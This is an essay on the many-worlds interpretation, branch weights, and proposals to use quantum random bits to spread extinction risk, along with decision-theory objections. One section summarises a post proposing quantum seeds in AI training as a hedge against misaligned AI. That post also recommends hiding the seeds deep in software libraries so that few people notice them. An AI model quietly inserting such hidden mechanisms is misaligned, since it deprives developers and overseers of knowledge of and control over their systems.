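# Deciding by quantum random bits: spreading catastrophe risk and getting round rules against harm

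## Branches, weights and quantum random bits

Universe Splitter is a phone app, on sale since 2009, that uses a quantum measurement to choose between two actions. The user types in the actions and presses a button, the app queries a device in Geneva over the internet, and one of the actions appears on the screen within seconds. The physicist Sean Carroll describes the process in Literary Hub's *If You Existed in Multiple Universes*, an excerpt from his 2019 book *Something Deeply Hidden*, using the choice between pepperoni and sausage on a pizza as his example. In the laboratory, a photon (a particle of light) hits a beam splitter, a partly silvered mirror that reflects some photons and lets others through. Each path has a detector, and the phone shows "pepperoni" or "sausage" depending on which one fires.

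On the textbook reading of quantum mechanics, there is one world and only one result occurs. Each detector has an even chance of firing, and if the phone shows "pepperoni", the sausage pizza never exists. On the many-worlds reading, which goes back to Hugh Everett's work of 1957, both results occur, in separate branches. One version of the user orders pepperoni, another orders sausage, and the two can't communicate. The app's maker, Eric Daniels, tells buyers on the App Store's *Universe Splitter* page that they will live out both options, in separate realities. Lev Vaidman, a physicist at Tel Aviv University, links to a similar tool, the Quantum World Splitter, from his home page.

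The promise depends on the user as well as the photon. *Can free will emerge from determinism in quantum theory?* (2012), a physics paper that mentions the same service as an amusing anecdote, adds the condition that the user must have pledged to obey the result. The measurement makes the phone show a different message in each course of events, but the user's actions differ only if the user plans to act on the message. Someone who orders pepperoni whatever the phone shows will eat pepperoni in both.

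### How branches form

Quantum mechanics describes the photon by a wave function, which gives each possible state a number called its amplitude. After the mirror, the photon is in a superposition, meaning that its wave function has two components, one for each path. If nothing records the path, an experimenter can bring the components back together and see them interfere, which would be impossible if the photon had simply gone one way.

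A detector's readout affects the circuits and air around it, then the phone, then the person holding the phone, until the state of everything nearby depends on which way the photon went. Nobody could undo all these effects, so in practice the components can no longer interfere. Physicists call this process decoherence. The textbook account adds collapse, which removes all but one component. The many-worlds account leaves out collapse, so both components remain. Since they no longer affect each other in practice, each continues as a separate course of events, or branch.

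Vaidman's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002, substantially revised June 2026), defines a world, his word for a branch, as the totality of macroscopic objects in a definite, classically described state. He grants that this definition holds only for all practical purposes. It leaves open whether a mouse that a cat has just swallowed is part of the cat, how far a cat must move before it counts as being somewhere else, and exactly when a split happens. Vaidman thinks this vagueness does no harm to the physics, because the wave function is exact and the word "world" serves only to connect it with experience. But the vagueness does make it doubtful that anyone could count branches.

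Many-worlds is also one interpretation among several. Gibney (2025), in *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?*, reported wide disagreement among physicists whom *Nature* polled for the centenary of quantum mechanics. Of more than 1,100 respondents, 36% preferred the Copenhagen interpretation, 17% preferred views that treat the quantum state as information, and 15% preferred many-worlds, according to the summary in Slashdot's *Physicists Disagree Wildly on What Quantum Mechanics Says About Reality*. An experiment could in principle decide between many-worlds and collapse, but it would need interference between branches, and so between macroscopically different states of a large object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry places even a superposition of a resonator with 10<sup>16</sup> atoms only at the threshold of the macroscopic. Any argument that starts from branching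 therefore depends on an interpretation that most physicists in the poll did not choose.

### Branch weight

Branches can have different weights. Suppose the mirror lets more light through than it reflects, so that the amplitudes are about 0.949 for transmission and 0.316 for reflection. Their squares are 0.9 and 0.1. Under the Born rule, which connects amplitudes with observation in quantum mechanics, these squares are probabilities, so a photon has a 90% chance of passing through. On the many-worlds view, the photon goes both ways, and the squared amplitudes are the weights of the two branches, 0.9 for transmission and 0.1 for reflection. Many writers call this quantity "measure"; Vaidman calls it the measure of existence.

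The person in the lighter branch notices nothing odd, because a branch's weight doesn't affect how things look or feel in it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. The weight does affect what results to expect over many trials. Someone who sends a thousand photons at this mirror should expect about 900 to pass through. A person who gave the two outcomes equal probability, because there is one branch for each, would expect about 500 and would nearly always be wrong. Vaidman therefore postulates that an outcome's probability is proportional to the total weight of all the branches that share it. Several physicists and philosophers have tried to derive this postulate from more basic assumptions, but their derivations remain in dispute.

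Further branching divides a branch's weight without changing the total. If the person in the 0.9 branch now makes a measurement with two equally weighted outcomes, that branch splits into two of weight 0.45, and together with the untouched 0.1 branch the total is still 1. Carroll therefore prefers to think of a split as cutting the existing universe into nearly identical slices, each with less weight than the original, rather than as creating a second universe. Much of the dispute over hedging depends on the further question of whether people ought to care about their branches in proportion to weight.

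### Quantum bits, pseudorandom bits and unknown facts

A quantum random bit is a 0 or 1 read from a measurement of this sort. On the many-worlds view, both values occur. The design in *A Fast and Compact Quantum Random Number Generator* gets its bits from photons at an even beam splitter, or from the polarization of single photons. Real devices only approximate the ideal. In a comment on the physicist Dave Bacon's blog post *Apps to randomize your world some using quantum physics* (2009), Daniels explained that the Geneva device uses a very dim light source instead of true single photons, and that it corrects its output to keep the odds of each bit even. The correction made him uneasy, although a physicist had told him that it probably did not affect the splitting, and he bought a second device without it. In an uncorrected device, the two weights may differ slightly from one half.

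Most random number software, by contrast, starts from a number called the seed and computes everything else by a fixed rule, so its bits are pseudorandom. If a person writes down a seed on Monday and runs the program on Tuesday, every branch that has formed in between contains the same seed. All versions of that person therefore get the same bits, even if they can't predict them.

Bacon had written such an app, with a seed taken from the time of day, and he argued half in jest that it splits the universe as well as Universe Splitter does. He reasoned that reading a clock is a physical measurement, and that on the many-worlds view every measurement causes branching. One of his readers replied that this yields at most one split, after which the sequence is deterministic. The reader's argument is stronger for anyone who wants a new split with each decision. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin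 of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, take a similar view of a well-isolated classical computer. They argue that its apparent randomness only reflects information already present in its initial state, and that quantum uncertainty enters when someone sets up that state. Pseudorandom bits therefore differ between branches only to the extent that their seeds differ.

A person can also base a choice on a fact that nobody present knows, such as whether the millionth digit of π is odd or even. Ignorance makes it reasonable to give each answer a probability of one half, but the digit is the same in every branch, so every version of the person does the same thing. Carroll had offered bets on this digit as a counterexample to the thesis that all practically useful probabilities have a quantum origin. Albrecht and Phillips reply that the randomness in such a bet lies entirely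 in the choice of which digits to bet on. Digits from 0 to 9 average 4.5 if they are evenly spread, but someone who knew enough of π could pick only positions that hold a 1. If a quantum device picks the position, the branches will differ because of the device.

It is less clear whether an ordinary coin toss divides the branches. Albrecht and Phillips estimate that the nerve signal behind a toss varies in timing by about a millisecond, and they trace the variation to the jostling of molecules in water, which they take to be entirely quantum. For a coin one centimetre across, with a hand speed and a flip speed of five metres a second, a millisecond's uncertainty at both the toss and the catch adds up to about half a turn, enough to change heads into tails. They concede that the model leaves out significant factors and present it as an argument for plausibility. Vaidman is more cautious. He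 considers how often the world splits outside the laboratory a complex question of physics, and says that if every situation produced many branches of sizable weight, nobody could predict the near future. A coin toss may well divide the branches, but the photon device is more useful because its weights are known in advance and the coin's are not.

### Harm rules and the running case

A harm rule is a constraint that forbids an act or plan because of the harm it causes, whatever good it also does. It differs from a goal of reducing harm. If killing one person would stop a murderer from killing two others, an agent whose goal is the least harm overall has a reason to kill, but an agent under a harm rule against killing must refuse.

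Carroll draws the corresponding distinction between consequentialists, who seek the best outcomes, and deontologists, for whom right action means following the right rules. He holds that many-worlds should not change deontologists' views, because an act that is wrong in itself stays wrong however many branches there are. That is plausible for a rule against lying, but less clear for a rule against causing harm, because on the many-worlds view the harm may occur in one branch and not in another. Carroll describes a case in which the interpretation matters. An ethical code values only equality, and an experiment has two equally likely outcomes, one very good for everybody and the other slightly good for everybody. In a single world, people are equal whichever outcome occurs, but in many worlds the people in one branch do much better than those in the other, so the code might forbid the experiment.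 Carroll calls the case artificial and doubts that inequality between branches should trouble anyone, but it shows that whether a rule permits an act can depend on which branches the rule covers.

The running example for comparing such rules is a machine that reads seven quantum bits. Seven bits have 2<sup>7</sup>, or 128, possible values, all with equal weight. If the bits come up as one particular string, say seven zeros, the machine painlessly kills a bystander, Ana. Otherwise it leaves her unharmed. Its owner gains in all 128 outcomes. The branches in which Ana dies have a total weight of 1/128, or about 0.8%.

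If the machine took its seven bits from a stored seed, or from digits of π at positions its builder had fixed long before, an owner who did not know the bits would still put the chance of Ana's death at 1 in 128. But Ana would die in either all or none of the branches that form between the owner's decision and the reading. Only quantum bits make 1/128 describe how her death is distributed over branches as well as how unsure the owner is.

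A harm rule can treat that distribution in several ways:

- A weight-based rule multiplies the harm in each branch by the branch's weight, or sets a cap on the total weight of harmful branches.
- A branch-counting rule looks at the number or share of harmful branches and ignores their weight.
- An any-branch rule forbids whatever causes the harm in at least one branch.
- A survivors-only rule assesses harm only in branches where some named party is still alive.

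The timing of the assessment also matters. Whole-plan assessment applies the rule once, before the machine reads its bits, while step-by-step assessment applies it to each act in turn, including those after the reading. An example from Carroll shows why this could matter. A philanthropist offers a physicist a million dollars if an electron's spin is measured as up, in return for one dollar if it is down, with even odds. The physicist should accept before the measurement. But a physicist who has already seen "down", and only then learns that a counterpart in the other branch is receiving the million, has no reason to hand over the dollar.

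One question about deciding in this way is whether it is a useful hedge. Carroll remarks that people who leave hard decisions to a quantum generator ensure that they take the better option in at least one branch. Some writers have proposed that humanity do the same, so that a catastrophe that depends on a risky choice never happens in every branch. A commenter under one such proposal, *Splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention*, objects that in a quantum world every event either already depends on quantum effects or is more or less determined. If extinction already depends on quantum effects, some branches will avoid it without anyone's help.

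The other question is whether using quantum random bits gets round a rule against harm. The machine's owner might plead that Ana dies only in branches with a total weight of 1/128, or that the bits, not the owner, determined her death. In *Many worlds, many selves*, Qureshi-Hurst argues that many-worlds casts doubt on two ordinary conditions for holding people morally responsible: that they are the same people who did the deed, and that they did it freely. If she is right, the physics gives the owner's plea some support. Otherwise, the owner may have broken the rule by switching the machine on.

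## Proposals to spread catastrophe risk across branches

Nuño Sempere published *Splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention* in February 2022, as a project of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute. He proposes using quantum random bits to make some important decisions, so that different branches face different dangers. If humanity then dies out in one branch, it may survive in another.

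He begins with a version that doesn't work. If a homeowner lets a quantum measurement choose the colour of a house, the house is blue in one branch and green in another, but an asteroid, a pandemic or a hostile AI that kills everyone in one branch will almost certainly kill everyone in the other. To spread the risk, the bits have to decide something big enough to affect whether the catastrophe happens.

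If the fates of two branches become independent, a 50% risk of extinction in each leaves a 75% chance that at least one survives. Without the split, the chance is 50%. Sempere states that the split doesn't improve anybody's own prospects. A person in either branch still faces a 50% risk, and the expected weight of surviving branches is still 50%.

Sempere describes two ways of spreading risk across branches. The first, general randomness, adds quantum bits to many decisions in the hope that some of them matter. For example, Elon Musk asked his Twitter followers whether to sell stock, but he could have used a quantum device to decide. One such sale probably wouldn't affect extinction, but many changes of that size might add up. Random.org could supply numbers from a quantum source, and so alter what many people do. Developers could give cryptocurrency contracts access to quantum bits, for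 instance to run lotteries in which every player wins in some branch. He guesses that projects like these would need less than 10 million in seed investment, which the funders might earn back.

The second way, targeted randomness, is to wait until a catastrophe looms and people face mutually exclusive options that look about equally good, then use a quantum bit to choose between them. Sempere's example is Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, using quantum dice to decide whether to invest in OpenAI or to double its initial investment. Another candidate is a large donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and a draw decides who allocates all of it. Nobody knows how big a decision has to be, but Sempere leans towards very big. He thinks shutting down OpenAI could be big enough but isn't very achievable. General randomness might also protect against man-made risks that nobody has thought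 of, and he suspects targeted randomness would do this less well.

He reports only one actual use, on a much smaller scale. The European Summer Program on Rationality, a summer school for students, used quantum randomness to decide some of its admissions, in 2019 if he has the year right. Commenters told him that Jaan Tallinn or Jan Kulveit had come up with a similar idea earlier. Other commenters argued that there are so many branches that some would probably survive anyway, and he later added a note that he was "no longer as excited".

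### How correlation limits the hedge

The hedge raises the figure from 50% to 75% only if the 50% reflects ignorance about facts that are already fixed. If extinction depended on later quantum events, some branches would survive even without the hedge.

In the discussion of Sempere's post, one commenter built a toy case of this kind from two fixed numbers, each a million bits long. The odds are simpler with two digits of π, at remote positions that nobody has computed. If a quantum bit comes up 0, humanity dies out if the first of these digits is odd. If the bit comes up 1, humanity dies out if the second is odd. Without the bit, the first digit alone determines the outcome in every branch.

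| Result | Without the quantum bit | With the quantum bit |
|---|---|---|
| Every branch survives | 50% | 25% |
| Half the weight survives | 0% | 50% |
| No branch survives | 50% | 25% |
| Expected surviving weight | 50% | 50% |

The bit makes total loss less likely and total survival less likely by the same amount.

Real decisions seldom make the fates of branches fully independent. The correlation between two fates, r, is 1 if the branches always survive or perish together, 0 if their fates are independent, and negative if one branch tends to survive when the other perishes. For two equal branches that each have risk p, the chance of losing both is p² + r·p(1−p). With a risk of 50%, the chance that at least one survives is therefore 75% − 25%·r, which is 52.5% for a correlation of 0.9 and 50.25% for 0.99.

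Sempere has in mind splitting many times rather than once. Suppose there are n branches of equal weight, each with risk p, and every pair has correlation r. The expected surviving weight is 1−p, whatever n and r may be. To find its variance, count each branch as 1 if it survives and 0 if it doesn't. Each branch has variance p(1−p), and each pair has covariance r·p(1−p). Summing over the n branches and the n(n−1) ordered pairs, and dividing by n² because each branch has weight 1/n, gives

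Var(surviving weight) = p(1−p)[1 + (n−1)r] / n.

When the correlation r between branches is 0, the variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of branches. At a risk p of 50%, ten independent branches have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, compared with 50 points when all branches have the same outcome. When r is 0.9, ten branches have a standard deviation of about 48 points, and a thousand branches only lower this to about 47. As n grows, the variance levels off at r·p(1−p). Making many small splits therefore can't make up for a high correlation, but Sempere notes that even a partial fall in correlation gives partial protection.

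Trivial choices leave r close to 1 because they seldom affect the facts on which survival depends. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the colour of a house makes no difference to humanity's fate, and a 1% chance that its effects grow until the second branch's fate is an independent draw. Then r is 0.99. Nobody knows the true figure for a house. Sempere doubts that small changes grow into changes in extinction risk unless somebody helps them to. In the discussion, someone defending this view compared extinction with the industrial revolution: small accidents could in principle have prevented it, but it would be odd to expect them to. One critic replied that painting a house differently a thousand years ago would have changed today's weather, which may be true, but humanity's fate could still be the same under different weather.

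In *All of Evan Ward's Comments + Replies*, a page that collects his contributions to the online forum LessWrong, Ward argues that large decisions mostly don't differ between branches already. Trillions of quantum events constantly occur in a brain, but a person makes few high-level decisions, and makes them in fairly predictable ways from little information. He infers that a person decides the same way in most recently formed branches, though he relies on plausibility and offers no measurements. If he is right, a quantum bit can create a difference that ordinary branching would seldom produce, at least in the short run.

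### An AI investment that might help or harm

The case for targeted randomness is strongest when one option is safe, the other is deadly, and nobody can tell which is which. A commenter on Sempere's post gave an example, with deliberately unrealistic numbers, about whether to speed up AI research in the United States. In the example, there is a 50% chance that investing brings a 98% risk of catastrophe and not investing brings none, and a 50% chance that the reverse is true.

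If every branch takes the same option, the expected risk is half of 98%, or 49%. It is also 49% with a classical coin that lands the same way in every branch. A quantum coin gives the same expected risk, because half the branch weight gets the safe option and the other half faces the 98% risk, but it ensures that at least half the weight survives.

According to the commenter, the quantum coin would also raise the probability that at least 40% of future worlds survive from 50% to 100%, and the probability that at least 40% meet with catastrophe from 48% to 99%. These figures are inconsistent, and the correct ones depend on what the 98% means. It may be the probability that the whole branch perishes, given that we don't know whether it will. Or it may be the share of the branch, by weight, that later quantum events destroy.

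| Chance that | Same option everywhere | Quantum coin |
|---|---|---|
| at least 40% of the weight survives (98% as ignorance) | 51% | 100% |
| at least 40% of the weight perishes (98% as ignorance) | 49% | 98% |
| at least 40% of the weight survives (98% as a share of weight) | 50% | 100% |
| at least 40% of the weight perishes (98% as a share of weight) | 50% | 100% |

If the 98% reflects ignorance, survival in one branch has a correlation of about −0.96 with survival in the other, since exactly one branch survives 98% of the time. The commenter compared the choice to roulette, where a player can put $100 on red or $50 each on red and black. The expected loss is the same, but a player who bets on both colours can be almost certain of the outcome.

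It is hard to think of a real decision like this. Somebody would have to be confident that a choice matters enormously but have no idea which option is better. A little evidence would make one option the better choice, and randomizing would then mean taking the worse option in some branches.

### The price of randomizing

Suppose one option carries a 10% risk of extinction and the other a 30% risk, where these percentages reflect our ignorance of what each option would do and the two outcomes are independent. If every branch takes the safer option, the expected surviving weight is 90%, and so is the chance that any branch survives. Choosing by a fair quantum coin lowers the expected surviving weight to 80%. But both branches then perish with probability 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%, so the chance that at least one survives rises to 97%.

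An uneven coin that favours the safer option reduces the expected surviving weight by less than an even one. The loss is w times the difference in risk, where w is the weight given to the riskier option. If seven quantum bits pick the riskier option in only one of their 128 outcomes, the loss is 20 points divided by 128, or about 0.16 of a point. The chance that some branch survives is still 97%. However, in the 7% of cases in which only the riskier option succeeds, the surviving weight is just 1/128. This arrangement therefore does little for someone who wants a sizable part of humanity's future to survive, and a better one would reduce the expected surviving weight by more.

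Sempere counts among his proposal's drawbacks that people often know which option is best, so added randomness would on average make decisions worse. He would like a better estimate of the benefit for comparison. Randomizing the summer school's admissions may have done little harm, if the organizers randomized only among applicants they rated about equally. But a place at a summer school is also unlikely to change the correlation between branches much. Decisions important enough to make the branches' fates differ tend to be ones on which people have gathered evidence, and deciding at random ignores that evidence.

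### Quantum seeds in the training of AI systems

*Everett Insurance as a Misalignment Backup*, a new LessWrong member's first post, applies the hedge to AI systems. Its author fears that a misaligned system, one whose goals conflict with those of the people it is meant to serve, could wipe out humanity in every future at once.

Computers give some reason for this fear. If a company trains a neural network from a stored seed and the result is dangerous, it will probably be dangerous in all the branches that have formed since the run began. The post mentions cosmic rays striking transistors as a rare exception.

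The post proposes taking the seeds from a quantum device instead, starting with the seeds for dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen numbers inside the network to zero. A program would fetch a quantum random number from an online service, scramble it with a hash function, and use the result to seed dropout in PyTorch, a common neural network library. Different branches would then zero different numbers, so the finished networks would differ. Later versions could also use quantum seeds when a trained system produces its answers, or build the quantum device into the chips. Some developers leave dropout out of their large language models, though the post's author believed that every such model used it. Training has other random steps that could use a quantum seed, such as setting the network's initial values.

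The quantum services that the author found charged about half a cent per request, so one request for each of a hundred layers would cost about 50 cents, which is negligible compared with the cost of training a large model. The author gives many-worlds a 5% probability but argues that the hedge is still worth having, because it costs little and could prevent great harm. This argument assumes that survival in some branches is a great benefit even if the expected surviving weight stays the same, and critics of the post dispute that assumption.

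Whether the hedge lowers the correlation depends on how much a seed changes the finished system. If networks trained from different seeds end up with the same dangerous goals, r stays near 1 and the quantum device achieves nothing. *Everett Insurance as a Misalignment Backup* acknowledges that the variation must be large enough to change behaviour, but does not estimate how large it would be. Large variation would also make AI systems less reliable, so the paper suggests a hash function that produces the same behaviour for the vast majority of quantum numbers and very different behaviour for a small fraction. Like the coin with odds of 1 in 128, this loses little on average, but if only the unusual systems turn out to be safe, only branches with a small total weight survive.

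The author also worries that people who believe in many-worlds might work less hard on making AI safe if they thought some branches would survive anyway. The post therefore recommends putting the quantum seeds deep inside the software libraries, where few people would notice them.

### Rescue by travel between universes

The proposals so far assume that survivors in one branch cannot help the dead in another. *Ontological uncertainty and diversifying our quantum portfolio* drops that assumption, which raises the expected number of lives saved.

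Its example has ten identical universes. In each, a surgeon lies bound on the tracks in front of a trolley, and there are two buttons that could stop it. Button A has a 10% chance of stopping the trolley in all ten universes and a 90% chance of stopping it in none. Button B uses a quantum generator to stop the trolley in exactly one universe. Button A saves 10 × 0.1 = 1 life on average, and button B saves one life for certain.

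Now suppose that people can travel between universes. After button B, the surviving surgeon can visit the other nine universes and revive each of the dead copies, so that all ten live. After button A, travel makes no difference, because either all ten copies are alive and need no help or all ten are dead and nobody is left to help. If q is the probability that such travel is possible, button B saves

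(1−q) × 1 + q × 10 = 1 + 9q

lives on average. It is the better choice as long as using the quantum generator costs less than 9q lives. For humanity as a whole, the post replaces the surgeon's copies with the species and revival with repopulation. It adds that a larger share of surviving universes would make the rescue faster and extend its reach, so surviving weight matters here too.

One reader asked whether ordinary randomness would work as well. The author replied that it wouldn't, because the rescue needs survivors who actually exist somewhere, and nobody can travel from one merely possible future to another.

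The difficulty is that q may be very small. The usual many-worlds account includes no way for a machine to carry people between branches. The post relies on the physicist David Deutsch's account of time travel, in which the traveller arrives in the past of a parallel universe, and on the fact that physicists have no final theory yet. A commenter gave a reason to think q is very small. If travel were feasible, a self-copying machine would have formed by chance somewhere in the multiverse and begun to spread from universe to universe. No such machines have overrun our universe, which suggests that travel is impossible or extremely hard, unless the machines are too rare to have got here yet. If q is one in a million, the quantum button is worth only nine millionths of a life more than the ordinary one.

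### Hedging between moral theories

Evan Ward's proposal concerns uncertainty about right and wrong. He imagines an agent called Amir who can't tell which of several moral theories is true, when the theories recommend incompatible actions. If Amir follows the same theory in every branch and it is false, he acts wrongly in all of them. Ward suggests that Amir use quantum bits to follow different theories in different branches, much as an investor diversifies a portfolio. His actions would then have real value in at least some branches.

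One reader understood the procedure as weighting each action in proportion to its estimated value. An action worth 2 would get two thirds of the weight and an action worth 1 would get one third, for an average of about 1.67. The reader objected that an agent who is sure of these values should take the better action and get 2. Ward agreed, but said he meant the idea more for agents who are unsure of their estimates. He also began calling it a decision procedure instead of a decision theory.

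Donald Hobson, another LessWrong member, put a case to Ward in which one theory has a 51% chance of being correct and the other 49%. If the agent follows the first theory everywhere, there is a 51% chance that all the weight gets the right action and a 49% chance that none does. Choosing between the theories with an even quantum coin guarantees that half the weight gets it. If the stakes are equal under both theories, the coin lowers the expected weight that gets the right action from 51% to 50%. With credences of 80% and 20%, it would lower it from 80% to 50%. Hobson prefers a third approach, which is to give each theory a share of influence equal to its probability and look for the best compromise in a single world.

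Philanthropists already make compromises of that sort. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss splitting donations among charities in proportion to the donor's credence in the moral theories that recommend each one. They note that donors distribute billions of dollars in something like this way. Since money can be divided, such a donor can diversify without quantum mechanics. Ward's method is more useful for choices that can't be divided, such as whether to have a child.

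A short LessWrong post, *Taking different actions in different manyworlds timelines*, suggests randomizing donations so that one AI alignment organization gets the full sum in some branches and another gets it in the rest, instead of dividing the sum between them in every branch. The post is aimed at people who think a second utopia adds less value than the first.

A made-up case shows when this would help. Suppose a donor can fund two organizations, only one of which has a workable approach, and nobody knows which. The sum needed for success is also unknown, but both facts are the same in every branch. The full sum has a 10% chance of being enough for the right organization, and half the sum has a 5% chance. If the donor divides the money in every branch, there is a 5% chance that all the weight is saved. If a quantum bit decides which organization gets the full sum, there is a 10% chance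 that half the weight is saved. The expected surviving weight is 5% either way, but someone who values the first surviving branches most will prefer the quantum bit. If success depended instead on quantum chance within each branch, both plans would save 5% of the weight for certain, so the donor would have no reason to use the bit.

Greg Egan's short story "Singleton" (2002) explores the opposite idea. Its narrator is troubled by the thought that whenever he does the right thing, versions of him in other branches fail to. He and his partner raise an artificial child whose mind runs on a processor shielded from its surroundings while it computes, so that her choices don't branch. The world around her still branches, so she may face different situations in different branches, but she makes only one decision in any given situation. Such a mind would appeal to someone who knows what is right,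 because no version of them would then do wrong. Ward's Amir doesn't know what is right, and with a mind like hers he would make the same mistakes in every branch.

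## Whether spreading the risk is worth anything

Sempere's hedge makes total extinction less likely, but it doesn't change the expected surviving weight. One commenter on his post concluded that no amount of splitting could raise the expected value of the future. The objection has three steps:

1. An act's value is the sum, over all branches, of each branch's weight multiplied by the value of what happens in it.
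2. Using a quantum bit to choose between two equally good options leaves that sum unchanged.
3. The hedge is therefore worth nothing.

Step 2 is arithmetic. If options A and B have values V(A) and V(B), and the bit gives A a weight of q, the randomized plan has value q·V(A) + (1−q)·V(B). If the options are equally good, the plan is as good as either. This remains true when we are uncertain about fixed facts, because averaging over that uncertainty is also a weighted sum.

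Step 1 combines two claims. The first is that a branch counts in proportion to its weight. The second is that value adds up across branches, so what one branch contributes doesn't depend on what happens in the others. A defender of the hedge can accept the first claim but has to reject the second.

### The case for a weighted sum

Some weighting of branches is hard to avoid. If every branch counted in full, a person could double the value of the world by measuring an electron's spin, without changing anyone's life.

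David Deutsch argued in 1999 that a rational believer in many-worlds would treat weights as other people treat probabilities. Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, turned his informal argument into a theorem. The theorem is about an agent who knows the weights and ranks bets on quantum measurements. Apart from consistent ranking, the main constraints on the agent's preferences are these:

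- Branching indifference: the agent doesn't care about a split that changes nobody's reward.
- State supervenience: preferences between acts depend only on the physical state in which the acts leave the agent's own branch.
- Diachronic consistency: if the agent's future selves in every branch will prefer one way of continuing to another, the agent prefers it now.

Suppose a measurement has two outcomes of equal weight, "up" and "down". One bet pays on "up" and another pays on "down". After the payment, the agent can erase the record of the result, and no future self will mind. Once the record is erased, both bets leave the same physical state, with a paid branch and an unpaid branch of equal weight, so the agent must be indifferent between them.

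Suppose a bet pays on an outcome of weight 2/3. The future self who gets the money can make another measurement with two equally weighted outcomes, and again won't mind doing so. That leaves three branches of weight 1/3, and the agent has the money in two of them. The bet is therefore exactly as good as one that pays on two out of three equally weighted outcomes. Wallace uses steps like these to show that only the total weight attached to each reward matters.

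To add up different rewards, Wallace gives a good reward R the value 1 and a poor reward S the value 0. For a reward T in between, there is some weight u at which the agent is indifferent between getting T for certain and a gamble that gives R in branches of total weight u and S in the rest. T then has the value u. Wallace replaces T with this gamble in every branch where it occurs. The future selves in those branches are indifferent to the change, so by diachronic consistency the agent is indifferent now. Only R and S remain, and the better act is the one with more weight on R. That weight equals the sum in step 1 of the objection. Hedging adds no value because T is replaced in each branch regardless of what the other branches contain.

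In *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, Greaves (2003) interprets the weights as degrees of care. She follows Derek Parfit, for whom survival matters because there will be later people with the right similarities and causal links to the present one. Someone about to split has several such successors and should care about them all. In her example, a person who hates olives decides whether to sign a form before a spin measurement. If they sign, the "up" successor eats olives and the "down" successor gets chocolate. If they don't, neither successor eats anything. If getting the chocolate is as good as eating the olives is bad, a person who cares about each successor in proportion to its weight should sign when "down" has more than half the weight.

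Greaves doesn't think the proof compels everyone to care about their branches in proportion to weight. Deutsch's version assumes that an agent is indifferent to how an experimenter carries out a measurement, and she finds this hard to justify for someone who cares about all their branches. She accepts weighting by branch as something close to a basic principle, and compares it with concern for one's own future. A person could consistently lack that concern, but that doesn't make it unreasonable for others to have it.

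Vaidman reaches the same principle by considering an experimenter who doesn't know which room he is in. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the experimenter takes a sleeping pill, and while he sleeps his assistants move him to room A or room B according to the result of a measurement. When he wakes, with his eyes still shut, he can sensibly wonder which room he is in. By Vaidman's postulate, his probabilities for the two rooms should match their weights. His successors in both rooms would give the same answer, so he can adopt it beforehand and care about each successor in proportion to its weight.

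Vaidman's entry describes recent papers on the Deutsch and Wallace derivation as mostly critical. Mandolesi (2018), in *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, examines the proof's concepts and axioms and denies that it shows rationality requires deciding by the weights. A long-standing worry is that the argument is circular, because Wallace relies on decoherence to pick out the branches, but physicists may already need the weights to justify ignoring the interference that remains.

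### Preferences about the whole set of branches

The philosopher Huw Price objects more directly to the adding. *Decisions, Decisions* (Price 2008) starts from the point that decision theory concerns whatever agents care about when they choose, whether or not they will live to see it. In a single world, nobody has to care about the outcomes that don't happen, because they don't exist. On the many-worlds view, all of them exist, so the whole set of branches is something new to have preferences about.

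Maximizing the weighted sum is one way of ranking whole sets of branches. According to Price, a person who ranks them differently has made no mistake in reasoning, because rationality governs how people pursue their preferences, not which preferences they have. Following the weighted sum would even be irrational for this person.

Price compares the branches to a family. A parent can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. The second will leaves six children better off and none worse off, but many people would think it worse because it is unjust. Concern for a group can therefore depend on how its members fare relative to one another. Price also doubts that a branch's low weight makes the suffering in it matter less, but the case for hedging depends only on his point about the group.

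In *One world versus many* (2009), the physicist Adrian Kent agrees that many-worlds gives people reasons they would lack in a single world. In many-worlds, someone who plans for the sake of their best possible future self knows that this self will exist, whereas in a single world they might sacrifice everything for a self who never exists. Papineau and Rowe argue in *The MWI and Distributive Justice* (2023) that believers in many-worlds should depart from the usual choices in one kind of situation, when people have unequal claims to something that can't be divided.

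Wallace replies that an agent with Price's concerns can make bad outcomes count for more and good ones for less, and still maximize a weighted sum. That answers some of Price's worries, but it doesn't help the hedger. An extinct branch is equally empty whether or not another branch survives, so no method that scores each branch separately can favor spreading the risk.

Wallace credits the philosopher Adam Elga with a closer parallel to the hedge. A student likes both physics and history and prefers physics, but most of all she wants one version of herself to study each. Wallace asks what would stop the version assigned to history from switching to physics, since the switch wouldn't hurt her counterpart. If she would switch, her preferences before and after the split conflict. If she wouldn't, she must value history chosen by the quantum process more than physics chosen against its result.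 In that case, history chosen by the quantum process counts as a different reward, and the weighted sum still holds.

Wallace's question also matters in practice. If a quantum bit assigns one branch a policy that its government believes is slightly worse, that government has a reason to ignore the bit. A survival hedge between unequal options therefore needs some way to hold the people in that branch to the assigned policy. If the options look equally good, nobody has a reason to switch.

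Price allows the hedger to care about how the risk is spread, but gives no reason to care about it in the way the hedge requires.

### A value function that rewards the hedge

Spreading the risk is worth something if value is a concave function of surviving weight, meaning that each extra unit of weight adds less value than the one before. Someone who values weight this way would rather have half of it survive for certain than take an even chance of all or none surviving.

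The square root is a simple example. It assigns the value 1 to the survival of every branch, about 0.707 to the survival of half the weight, and 0 to total extinction. Suppose again that humanity's fate depends on an uncomputed digit of π, with a 50% risk. Without a quantum bit, the expected value is 0.5. With a bit that makes the two halves depend on different digits, it is

0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × √0.5 + 0.25 × 0 ≈ 0.604.

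A person with this value function would accept a rise in each branch's risk from 50% to almost 60% if that were the only way to make the two fates independent. But they would give up very little to randomize trivial choices. If the correlation between the branches' fates is 0.99, the expected value rises only from 0.5 to about 0.501.

They also wouldn't always want an even coin toss. In the earlier case of a 10% risk and an independent 30% risk, the expected square root is 0.9 if every branch takes the safer option. An even coin toss lowers it to about 0.87. The best plan gives the riskier option about 6% of the weight, which raises it to about 0.909.

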